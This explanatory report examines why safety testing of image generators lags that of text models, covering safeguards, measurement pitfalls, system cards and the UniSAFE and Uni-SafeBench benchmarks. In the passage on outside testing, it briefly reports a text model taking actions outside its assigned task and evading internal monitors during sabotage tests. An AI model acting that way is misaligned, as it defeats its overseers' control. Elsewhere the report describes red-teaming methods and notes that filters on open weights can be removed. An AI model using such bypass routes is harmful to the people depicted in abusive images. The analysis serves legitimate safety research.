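# Why safety evaluations of image generators lag behind those of text models

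## How image generators are guarded, and what it means to test them

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits images from a written request, sometimes with pictures as further input. Examples include the image tool in ChatGPT, Google's Nano Banana models and the FLUX models that anyone can download. People use them to make posters, diagrams and birthday cards, but some also make sexual pictures of people they know, forged documents, or news photographs of events that never happened. Developers add safeguards to prevent such misuse, and safety testing checks whether those safeguards work. Text models, such as chatbots, have safeguards too, but testers examine image generators less often, score the results less reliably and publish less about them.

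### From a request to a picture

Most image generators use a method called diffusion. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, describe it as two chains of small steps. The forward chain ruins a training picture by adding a little random noise at a time:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the picture before step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets how much noise is added. After enough steps, only static remains. The model learns to reverse this process. Given a noisy picture and the step number, it predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and removes noise step by step, while a text encoder (a network that turns the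 request into numbers) steers each step towards the request.

A unified multimodal model can take in and produce both text and images. Zhao and colleagues sort these models into three designs. Some use diffusion. Others divide the image into tokens, which are entries from a fixed visual codebook, and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Hybrids generate text token by token and images by diffusion. In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into its main multimodal model, GPT-4o, whereas the older DALL·E 3 belonged to a separate series (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025).

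The change matters for safety because unified models accept more than a single text prompt. A user can upload two photographs and ask for a blend, or edit one picture over several turns. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for unified models, that a harmless instruction and a harmless photograph can together produce a harmful image. Checking the instruction and the photograph separately will miss this harm.

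A diffusion model returns different pictures for the same request because each run starts from different random noise. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of five tulip pictures made from one request and five independent samples of noise. Some samples lead to images that follow the request closely even under weak steering, while others lead to images that drift away from it even under strong steering. In token-by-token models, the randomness usually comes from how the system picks each token. With both kinds of model, a tester who sends a request once sees only one of many possible images, and the next may break a rule that the first did not.

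Researchers try to remove the chance by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer derives its random values, but the image can still change depending on what else the processor is handling. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) held the request and seed constant for six models and compared an image made alone with the same image made in a batch, alongside other requests. Exact repeats of a run gave identical images, but changing the batch usually altered them. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, one diffusion model stayed at 0.96 to 0.98, while a model that builds images token by token fell to 0.229 even when it always took the most likely token. Most of the altered images were just as good as the originals, and the researchers did not measure whether any became unsafe. They still ask that safety audits report the hardware and batch settings, which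 outsiders testing a commercial service normally cannot find out.

### One request, five safeguards

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed adult neighbour to a commercial service and asks for a nude version.

One safeguard is applied months earlier, when the developer chooses the training images. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters out several kinds of nude and pornographic material along with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model trained on few images of something should draw it badly, but models also combine what they have learned, so they can produce an unlawful picture from lawful parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared five copies of a model trained on data with no unsafe images with five trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe output by only a few percentage points.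 The copies trained without unsafe images still produced them at a rate between 16.7% and 18.8% (a 95% confidence interval), against 21.5% to 22.1% for the others.

The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the request before the system makes an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is the safety document that a developer releases with a model) describes the filter as a language model that compares the request with company policy. A second model, the monitor, then examines both the text and the uploaded photograph. The neighbour's photograph looks harmless on its own, and only the accompanying text reveals the problem.

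If the request gets through, the generator's own training may stop it. In a chat product, the model can decline in words. A plain diffusion model can't, because running it always produces a picture. "Refusal" there means producing a picture other than the one the user wanted. Black Forest Labs, for example, had people label its models' outputs, noting whether the model had ignored the request, cropped the image or obscured the offending part. OpenAI similarly trains for "safe completions", which turn a bad request into a harmless image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, on hostile requests, 22.0% of the images generated in instant mode broke policy, compared with 6.7% in "thinking" mode, which has this training. OpenAI credits the training, but the thinking mode also reasons and searches the web before it draws, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

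The output classifier checks the finished image and blocks it if it appears to break a rule. At OpenAI, the same monitor does this before the user sees the image.

Finally, the company can act on the account. OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards for patterns of biological misuse and suspends some offenders. For requests that sexualise children, Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes a stricter routine from November 2026: a warning screen, a pointer to specialist help, a 24-hour suspension and, for repeat offenders, possible permanent removal.

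A service that runs on a company's own servers can use all five safeguards, but a model that people download has only the effects of two built in, data filtering and safety training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can also supply filters as separate programs. Black Forest Labs does this, and its licences for its most capable open models require people to use them. However, *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that once code and weights are public, people can run the generator without the filters. Nobody monitors accounts on a private computer. The company also cannot recall released copies if a fault turns up later, and its own tests did not cover modified versions of its weights.

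So testing a model is different from testing a service, even when both have the same product name. According to *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), most past research on attacking image generators used open diffusion models, which are much easier targets than commercial services that combine prompt filters, trained avoidance and output checks.

### The harms that tests look for

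The harm in the example above is nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. It is hard to label. The labelers for Black Forest Labs had to decide whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify the person from the request, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to make or possess in most countries, and in many of them the law also covers AI-generated material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of CSAM found in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The count includes only what this British organisation found, so it depends on how the organisation searched as well as on how much material exists.

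Tests have covered graphic violence and hateful imagery from early on, but people agree about them less than one might expect. Kharlapenko and colleagues had annotators rate images and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and only 0.24 for hate.

Forged documents and false images of public events are a different problem because they can look inoffensive, as a fake bank statement does. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm, meaning harm from what an image enables and not only from what it depicts. Their benchmark has 669 requests for things such as fabricated records, simulated app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Eleven current generators refused 2.45% of them on average.

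Two studies point to different conclusions about how much damage the generated images could do. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several model families and found that they copy the look of identity papers but not the structural and forensic details. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the danger of forensic-grade forgeries. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three AI models rated the images highly for usability, but they judged only what was visible. Both findings can be right, because a fake payslip can fool a landlord who sees it on a phone and still fail at a bank.

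The most recent evidence on public events is about elections. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated in October disinformation tests that the Center had run on six image generators in the spring, and found that one company had clearly improved.

Developers and researchers build their own lists around this core. OpenAI reports on nine categories, including extremism and self-harm. Lee and colleagues use seven for images, and Zhu and colleagues cross ten risk domains with five harmful functions. Overall "unsafe" percentages based on different lists can't be directly compared.

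### The vocabulary of measurement

Red teaming means trying to make a system break its own rules so that its developers can measure and fix the failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests with a fixed scoring rule. Both need a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation. The attack success rate is the share of test requests that produce what the judge counts as a violation.

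In a hypothetical test, testers send 100 hostile requests to a generator and get 100 images. Careful human reviewers decide which images break the rules, and an output classifier also examines them all.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the image | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Classifier passes the image | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are true violations, here 15 of 25 (60%). Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20 (75%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, here 10 of 80 (12.5%).

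The attack success rate depends on what testers measure and how they judge the images. The generator alone failed on 20 of 100 requests. With the classifier as a safeguard, five bad images reach the user, so the rate for the whole service is 5%. If the testers had saved money by using the classifier as the judge, they would have reported a rate of 25%, and ten of those 25 "successes" would have been harmless pictures.

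Precision also depends on how common violations are in the traffic. Suppose the same classifier screens 10,000 ordinary images, of which 100 are violations. It catches 75 of those but also flags about 1,238 of the 9,900 harmless images, so its precision drops below 6%. Figures from a hostile test set are therefore a poor guide to how often a service annoys honest users.

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a real table of this kind. Hostile requests in instant mode produced 3,112 images. A judge model graded each image ten times and, by consensus, found 685 violations. The image check caught 598 of them (87.3% recall) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658, or 96.1%. The 27 they missed are 3.9% of the violating images but 0.9% of all images, so it matters which figure a headline uses. The table doesn't show how many harmless images the checks blocked.

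Zhu and colleagues ran safety detectors on 500 harmful and 200 harmless images from their benchmark's categories. One of them, ShieldGemma 2, flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its verdict carries practically no information on this material. A reader needs both rates to see this. Judges fail in the same way. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked a nudity detector common in earlier research against human labels on DALL·E 3 images, and it caught only 8% of the images that people had labeled as nudity.

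In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which is worthless however large the sample. They also distinguish the judge's verdict, which is all testers have, from the verdict testers want to know, which an ideal expert would reach by applying the policy.

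In OpenAI's April 2026 card, 0.9% of the images from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode were violations that got past the filters. In the card for its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the baseline, and its figure is 1.64%. A new set of requests or a new grader could produce that gap even if the product's safety hadn't changed.

### Four things "lag" can mean

In the simplest sense, safety evaluations of image generators lag if there are fewer of them than of text models, which can be checked by counting. They can also lag in reliability, since a field can run hundreds of tests with a judge that misses most violations. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing judges' decisions with people's and from repeating experiments.

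Safety evaluations of image generators can also lag in how much detail is published. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, gives scores with error margins for nine aspects of image quality, alongside the scores of competing models. For content safety, it lists banned content, mitigations and kinds of evaluation, including red teaming by specialist teams, but gives no score. Google DeepMind evidently did the testing, but outsiders cannot tell what the results were.

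The remaining sense of "lag" is that safeguards are weaker for images than for text. Lee and colleagues found that nearly all the unified models they tested failed more often when producing images than when producing text. But their image and text requests came from separate lists of harms, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap.

If the gap is real, poor testing could well be the cause. A developer that seldom tests will miss failures, one with a bad judge will fix the wrong ones, and one that publishes nothing gives outsiders little evidence to use in pressing for fixes. But weak safeguards do not prove poor testing. A company can test thoroughly, see the failures and release the product anyway, or decide that a category of harm lies outside its policy. OpenAI publishes far more safety figures for its image models than Google DeepMind does in its card for Nano Banana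 2, yet OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused only 5.38% of the requests on FVH-Bench, the highest rate among the eleven generators tested.

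## What counts of evaluations and release documents show

### How many evaluations cover images

Researchers at Google DeepMind made the first systematic count of safety evaluations of generative AI. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) includes every evaluation that the researchers and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. A publication qualified if it contained an evaluation and reported results from using it on a generative system. Benchmarks, red teaming of a particular system and studies of how people use a system were all eligible. The researchers sorted the evaluations by kind of output, type of harm, and whether they covered the system alone, people using it or its effects on society.

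Three quarters of the evaluations targeted text. The rest covered images, audio or combinations of media, with four evaluations for audio and none for video. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered text only, even though images are an obvious place to look for stereotypes.

Weidinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that text got more attention because text systems spread fast and research followed the users. They do not test this idea, but it fits the fact that image generators are not newer than chatbots. The paper lists image models from 2021 and 2022 among the early systems, so a late start cannot explain the shortage of evaluations. The researchers also stress that nobody had worked out where harm was likely and then focused the tests there. They give reasons to expect trouble with images in particular. Violent or sexual content is more shocking in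 a picture than in a description. A text model can also hedge or offer several answers, whereas an image model asked for a wedding has to show the customs of a particular culture.

Much the same team repeated the exercise with a more formal search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of policy organisations, read developers' system cards, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Again, the vast majority assessed only text, and few assessed images or text and images together.

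The search may have undercounted work on images. Its terms included the names of major commercial models, such as OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen and Parti, but not Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, the open model family that many academic studies of image safety have used. The general search terms and the citation search would have caught some of those studies, and only a great many missed papers would overturn a majority this large. Still, the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding of a majority. Rauh and colleagues also read only English-language publications.

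The two counts cannot show a trend, because their cut-off dates are only about two months apart. Later papers repeat the finding without updating it. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) cites the count of more than 200 evaluations and lists their concentration on text as one of the gaps that a new commercial testing tool should help to close. The tool can also test image generators, but the study uses it to test 20 language models with 250 requests.

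It is therefore unclear whether the imbalance has narrowed since 2023. Researchers have published many more image benchmarks, but they have also kept publishing text evaluations, so the ratio could have moved in either direction. An equal split would be an odd target, since text models also write code, give medical advice and operate other software, all of which need their own tests. Rauh and colleagues put more weight on the empty cells in their grid than on the totals. Each empty cell is a harm and a kind of output for which developers have no existing evaluation to use.

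### Three OpenAI cards for image models

Release documents provide more recent evidence, because developers publish one with most new models. OpenAI's are the most useful for comparison, since the company has described the safety of its image generators several times in two years.

The March 2025 addendum on image generation in GPT-4o is the broadest. OpenAI hired outside red teamers from its own network and from Scale AI, let them try any tactics, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. OpenAI scored each result on whether the system had produced something against policy and whether it had refused something that policy allows.

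The second score matters because a system that refuses everything never produces a bad image. With only the prompt and output filters switched on, 4.5% of the red teamers' conversations produced a violation, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also decline, violations fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, violations fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, but the increase in wrongful refusals was larger, from 8.3% to 20.5%. These figures let readers disagree with the company about whether the drop in violations justified the extra refusals.

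The same document reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a person without further detail ("a doctor", for example), drew a man 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the older DALL·E 3. It also gives results for a classifier that decides whether an uploaded photograph shows a child. The classifier identified 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it labeled as such showed something else. OpenAI presents these errors as the result of deliberate caution.

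Some of the numbers are less reliable than others. The human-made test on instructions for illicit activities has 25 examples, and the reported safety score is 0.999. If each example were scored once as pass or fail, the score could be 0.96 or 1 but nothing in between. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or used a finer scale, but the addendum does not explain the calculation.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published thirteen months after the addendum, is less than half as long but describes the measurement better. Besides the repeated grading and the separate results for each filter, described earlier, it reports the same measures for thinking mode as for instant mode. The filters missed 12.5% of the violating images in thinking mode and 3.9% in instant mode. The final rates of unsafe output were nearly the same only because thinking mode produced far fewer violating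 images before filtering. But the card has no figures for wrongful refusals or bias, and no breakdown by type of harm.

In the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI again breaks down the results by category but no longer gives sample sizes. The card covers nine categories for two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, next to the results for Images 2.0. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% of hostile tests and Flare in 1.41%.

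| | March 2025 (GPT-4o) | April 2026 (Images 2.0) | September 2026 (Images 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe results on hostile tests, all safeguards on | 2.9% (human-written), 2.5% (automated) | 0.9% (instant), 0.8% (thinking) | 1.09% (Sunburst), 1.41% (Flare) |
| Breakdown by type of harm | Three groups | None | Nine categories |
| Sample sizes | Yes, by group | Yes | No |
| Wrongful refusals | Yes | No | No |
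| Bias in who appears | Yes | No | No |
| Separate detection rates for prompt and image checks | No | Yes | No |
| Tests for statistical significance | No | No | Yes |
| Outside testers named | Red teaming network, Scale AI | None | None |
| New tests for severe risks | None | Biology | Biology and cybersecurity |

The missing sample sizes can be partly worked out from the reported percentages. In the extremism category, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image in 2.56% of tests and both new versions in 0.00%. The smallest test set that could produce all the percentages in that category has 39 requests, so the improvement may consist of a single image. For sexual content, the smallest possible set has 193 requests, in which case the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% would be from four images to one. OpenAI notes that sample sizes affect precision and that none of the differences in unsafe images shown was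 statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. This evidence supports only the conclusion that Images 2.5 is about as safe as its predecessor on these requests.

OpenAI's disclosure of its grading method and statistics became clearer in 2026, while whole subjects disappeared. Its reporting on wrongful refusals, for example, stops in March 2025. OpenAI released another generator, Images 2.6, in November 2026. *Deployment safety*, the index page for the company's cards, describes the accompanying document as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (ways to trace where a picture came from).

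### The cards for text models

OpenAI's text models get a longer list of tests than its image generators. The contents page of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published in October, has separate entries for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), jailbreaks spread over several turns, and prompt injection (hostile instructions inside material the model reads). It also has entries for users under 18, health, mental health with simulated users, false statements, and cases that real users had flagged. Several more cover whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives people.

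A fair comparison of the two lists includes only tests that make sense for both kinds of model, since an image generator does not, for example, give health advice in conversation. An image service can face an attack spread over several turns, because people edit pictures step by step. It also has users under 18, and some of its users flag bad results. The September image card reports no separate results for any of these three areas. In the card, OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but it gives no figures from them.

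Outside testing of text and image models also differs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, both examined GPT-6 Astra, a text model that OpenAI released in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that the institute found the model still took actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases after testers had made the limits explicit. OpenAI also discloses unfavourable findings of its own in the Astra card, including that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Neither of the two 2026 image cards names an outside organisation that tested the product, though the April card mentions a bioweapons expert without identifying the person's employer.

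OpenAI (2026), a model card published in November 2026 for a classifier that detects CSAM in images, is an exception to this pattern. Its contents page lists evaluation on stored data and in live use, performance across demographic groups, testing by partners, and known limitations. That is more than either of the 2026 cards for image generators offers. Other companies build the classifier into their own systems, so they need to know how often it makes mistakes. Members of the public who use an image generator have a similar interest in its error rates, but they are not in a position to ask for them before signing a contract.

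### Other makers of image generators

Google DeepMind researchers carried out both of the counts described above and argued that the lack of image evaluations was a problem. Yet the company's 2026 card for Nano Banana 2 lists kinds of safety evaluation without giving a content-safety score. The researchers may well have different jobs from the people who write the cards, and a paper about the field does not commit their employer to anything, but their work shows that the company must have known about the gap.

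Black Forest Labs discloses more about human judgement than OpenAI does. It explains how its labelers sorted the images, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the evaluation. OpenAI's two 2026 cards rely on an automated grader for everything except the expert's check on biology. Both companies, however, were assessing their own products.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, rates AI companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It offers the clearest comparison for Midjourney, whose main product is an image generator, and xAI, which offers image generation alongside its chatbot Grok. The two companies shared the lowest score, 14 out of 100, while the average was about 40. The index covers much more than safety testing, so the score does not measure how well either company tests its image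 generator, but it does mean that outsiders have very little public information to judge by. Image generation alone cannot explain the low scores, because xAI is mainly known for a text model.

### Do companies test text more because its risks are worse?

One explanation for the difference is that companies rank risks by severity and that the worst ones come mostly from text models. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, outlines the company's procedure. Its safety teams first identify possible risks and then decide which to measure, guided by internal policies and two internal councils, one of them devoted to the safety of artificial general intelligence.

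OpenAI's ranking is easier to inspect. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks, tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Sexual deepfakes, gore and false political images fall instead under the company's usage policies, which amount to ordinary content moderation, enforced by filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three text models, treats all three as "High" in the biological and cyber categories, which calls for extra safeguards.

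OpenAI applied this framework to image models gradually. In March 2025, it stated in a footnote that GPT-4o's image generation required no severe-risk tests beyond those already done for the model itself. By April 2026, generated images could contain long, accurate text and diagrams, and the company asked a bioweapons expert to review images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. In a few cases, the expert found the images accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model were rated High in biology. It wrote a special image policy and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind.

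None of this special treatment applied to sexual deepfakes of adults, although the same card names more convincing deepfakes as the model's new danger. The published evidence on sexual deepfakes of adults is an overall score from an automated test. CSAM gets much more attention than other content harms. By 2025, OpenAI was comparing uploads with a database of known material, reporting matches to the US clearing house for such cases and banning the accounts. So "ordinary content moderation" covers very different levels of effort, and the law probably explains part of the difference.

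The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, ranks risks in a similar way. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over an AI system; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. An appendix lists CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery among the wider risks to consider, but each company judges whether they are serious enough to count as systemic. The chapter also applies only to the most powerful models, so a specialist image company may fall outside it.

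There is a good case for such a ranking. A biological attack could kill an enormous number of people, and nothing would undo it. Few people can judge whether instructions for such an attack would work, so it makes sense for them to look first at the systems most likely to produce those instructions. In April 2026, OpenAI argued that image models pose no meaningful cyber or self-improvement risk because they cannot write and run code. Content moderation, by contrast, is an established trade with established tools, and most of its failures affect one or a few people at a time.

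The counterargument is that total harm depends on the number of incidents as well as the severity of each. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If one in a million were a sexual image of a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be 4,000 a week. The true rate is unknown, and the published failure rates can't be used to estimate it because they come from requests designed to cause failure. The harm is also already happening, as the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse material shows, while a biological attack planned with an infographic remains a possibility. Victims of such pictures would probably not consider the harm minor. Rauh and colleagues add that people remember images better than text and may find them harder to put out of mind.

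Whether or not OpenAI is right to put a small chance of catastrophe ahead of a steady flow of smaller harms, that priority explains only part of the gap. It accounts for the experts, the special monitoring and much of the extra length of the text cards. But text models also get more testing for harms outside the three tracked categories. The October 2026 card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has entries for two benchmarks on mental health alone, though mental health, like deepfakes, is not a Preparedness category. OpenAI evidently does test for everyday harms in detail when it thinks the product calls for it. The company's priorities also don't explain why figures for wrongful refusals appeared in 2025 and were gone in 2026, since image harms did not become a lower priority in between. If the company still collects those figures, it could publish them without taking anything away from work on biological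 weapons.

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues attributed the gap to lower adoption of image generators, but this explanation has also become weaker. It may explain how the gap began, but at 4 billion images a week, image generators clearly have enough users to deserve attention.

### What a count leaves out

A count of publications includes only the evaluations that people publish. Rauh and colleagues allow for this, concluding that the neglected harms often go untested "or that assessments go unreported". Outsiders cannot tell these two possibilities apart, though the first calls for new tests and the second only for disclosure. The large companies clearly leave some assessments unreported. OpenAI refers to evaluations involving minors that it does not report, and Google DeepMind lists tests without their results.

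Counts also don't distinguish careful evaluations from poor ones. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good safety evaluations exist and underestimate how long it takes to develop one. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this, but the history of image testing offers an example. Winogender and WinoBias, two widely used tests of gender bias, began as narrow checks on whether a language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them as general measures of social bias, and, as Rauh and colleagues recount, their basic design inspired bias checks on images in OpenAI's card for DALL·E 2. Researchers building new image tests also settled on gender and occupation. A count includes each of these as another evaluation of an image model, even though most other forms of bias remain unmeasured.

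Rauh and colleagues see borrowing evaluations from text models as a reasonable first step that can give false reassurance, and OpenAI's severe-risk tests for Images 2.5 show why. OpenAI gave the image model its existing biology and cyber questions for language models, asked it to draw a picture containing its working and final answer, and graded only the answer. Both versions of the model stayed below the High threshold. The tests measured what the model knows and can work out, but not how much a clear diagram would help someone who could not have followed the same instructions in words, which is closer to what the bioweapons expert examined in April. OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards in place anyway, which was sensible given this evidence.

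A good test also resembles the way people use the product. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from aviation, transport and drug testing, the first of which is that measurements must apply to real-world performance. Of the three image cards, only OpenAI's March 2025 addendum includes such a test, using written requests modelled on real use and chosen from across the safety categories. With all safeguards on, 6.8% of the results broke policy, more than twice the rate for conversations that red teamers had designed to break the system. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The realistic requests may have included more borderline cases, or the safeguards may have been better at recognising obvious attacks than ordinary people's inappropriate requests. The 2026 cards report results only for hostile requests, so they do not show whether realistic requests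 still lead to a higher rate of violations.

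## Benchmarks for text and images together, and for images alone

OpenAI tests its image generators and its text models on different requests, so its system cards cannot show whether a single system has weaker safeguards for images than for text. That comparison requires a benchmark that tests the same models on both kinds of request. Researchers published two such benchmarks in spring 2026.

### One system, seven tasks

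UniSAFE (March 2026) has 6,802 test cases across seven tasks. In four of them, the system must produce an image: generating one from a text prompt, editing one, combining two, or building one up over four turns. In the other three, the system answers in text, and the request is given as text, as an image of text, or split between an image and a question.

Lee and colleagues started with the harmful outputs and worked backwards. For each type of harm, they chose 20 short phrases, each naming one forbidden thing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro expand the phrases into descriptions of finished outputs. They then prepared a way to elicit each output in every task, so each of the 781 target pictures gives four test cases and each of the 1,226 text targets gives three.

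Three AI models judged the results: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict and a severity rating, from 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless output up to 3 for high risk. The attack success rate averages the three judges' verdicts and gives every category of harm equal weight. These are the rates for the two commercial systems, both of which have since had successors:

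| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Building a picture over four turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text from a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture of writing | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% |

(In their discussion, Lee and colleagues put GPT-5's text rates below 5%, which does not match their own table.)

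The four picture tasks allow the fairest comparison here because they all test for the same forbidden results. GPT-5 produced a violation in about a quarter of plain requests and a third of requests that combined two pictures. Gemini did worse at editing than at plain requests, and worst over several turns, but combining pictures made no real difference.

The set may put Gemini at a disadvantage. Gemini's image generator made the starting pictures for the editing and combining tasks, and Lee and colleagues dropped any case in which it refused, so the remaining cases in those tasks all start from pictures that Gemini did not refuse to make.

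The open-weight models produced fewer violations than the commercial systems when combining pictures (27.6% on average, against 39.2%). Lee and colleagues suspect that the open-weight models often failed to understand the instruction and produced something harmless by accident. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than effective safeguards.

### Is the gap between pictures and text real?

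The main comparison is between 26.4% and 6.2% for GPT-5, and between 44.0% and 36.4% for Gemini. It is not strictly like for like, because the two lists of harms differ. They share six categories, but only the picture list covers copyright and people's rights in their likeness, and only the text list covers hacking, privacy and financial scams. Picture requests also hide the forbidden content in a plausible scene, while text requests hide it in a task such as translating or summarising, and one disguise may be harder to detect than the other.

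For Gemini, Lee and colleagues compared two different models, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

The choice of judge also matters, and here the published detail is good enough to check. These are the attack success rates from each judge separately, for plain written requests:

| Judge | GPT-5, pictures | GPT-5, text | Gemini, pictures | Gemini, text |
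|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 2.1% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 28.5% | 12.3% | 48.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.4% | 4.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% |

Every judge rated GPT-5's pictures worse than its text, although the gap varied from about double to thirteenfold. For Gemini, the result depended on the judge, and GPT-5 nano rated the text slightly worse than the pictures. Three people who rated a subset of the outputs for severity also found Gemini's text worse, giving it an average of 1.69 against 1.42 for the pictures. They rated GPT-5's pictures worse than its text, at 0.92 against 0.63.

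UniSAFE gives solid evidence of a gap in GPT-5 and weak evidence of one in Gemini. GPT-5's refusals suggest a cause for its gap. It mostly refused text requests in its own words, as safety training teaches a model to do, but whenever a picture request was refused, a filter outside the model had blocked it. GPT-5's training to refuse may have little effect when the task is to draw, which would leave only the filter to block harmful requests.

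### Unified models and the text models inside them

Developers build most open unified models by training a text model further to process and generate images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the original model's safety training. Their April 2026 benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks. An output counts as safe only if it passes two checks, one of the output alongside a summary of what the user wanted and one of the output alone.

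Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, gave safe answers to 98.1% of 630 harmful text requests. Three unified models built from it gave safe answers to fewer of the same requests: 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel. None of the requests included an image, so trouble reading images cannot explain the drop.

Peng and colleagues looked for the cause in the first word of each answer, because a refusal is usually recognizable from the start. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. On these 630 requests, Qwen2.5 assigned 94% of its probability to first words that lead to a refusal, while Tar-7B assigned them 17% and Bagel almost none.

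That is good evidence that the extra training wiped out a habit, but weaker evidence that learning to draw was the cause. Qwen2.5-VL, which learned to read pictures but not to make them, was safe on 98.7% of the text requests. Peng and colleagues list it among the models with safety training of their own, but do not list Bagel or Tar-7B there. They also contrast Janus-Pro, a unified model that was safe on 63.5% of text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which was safe on 97.8%. But Janus-Pro started from a base model, and so did DeepSeek-VL-Base, which cannot draw and scored 64.8%. The difference between 65% and 98% is roughly the effect of safety training, with or without a picture generator attached. The more likely cause of the unified models' lower scores is that developers of open unified models skip safety training, or do not repeat it after the new training.

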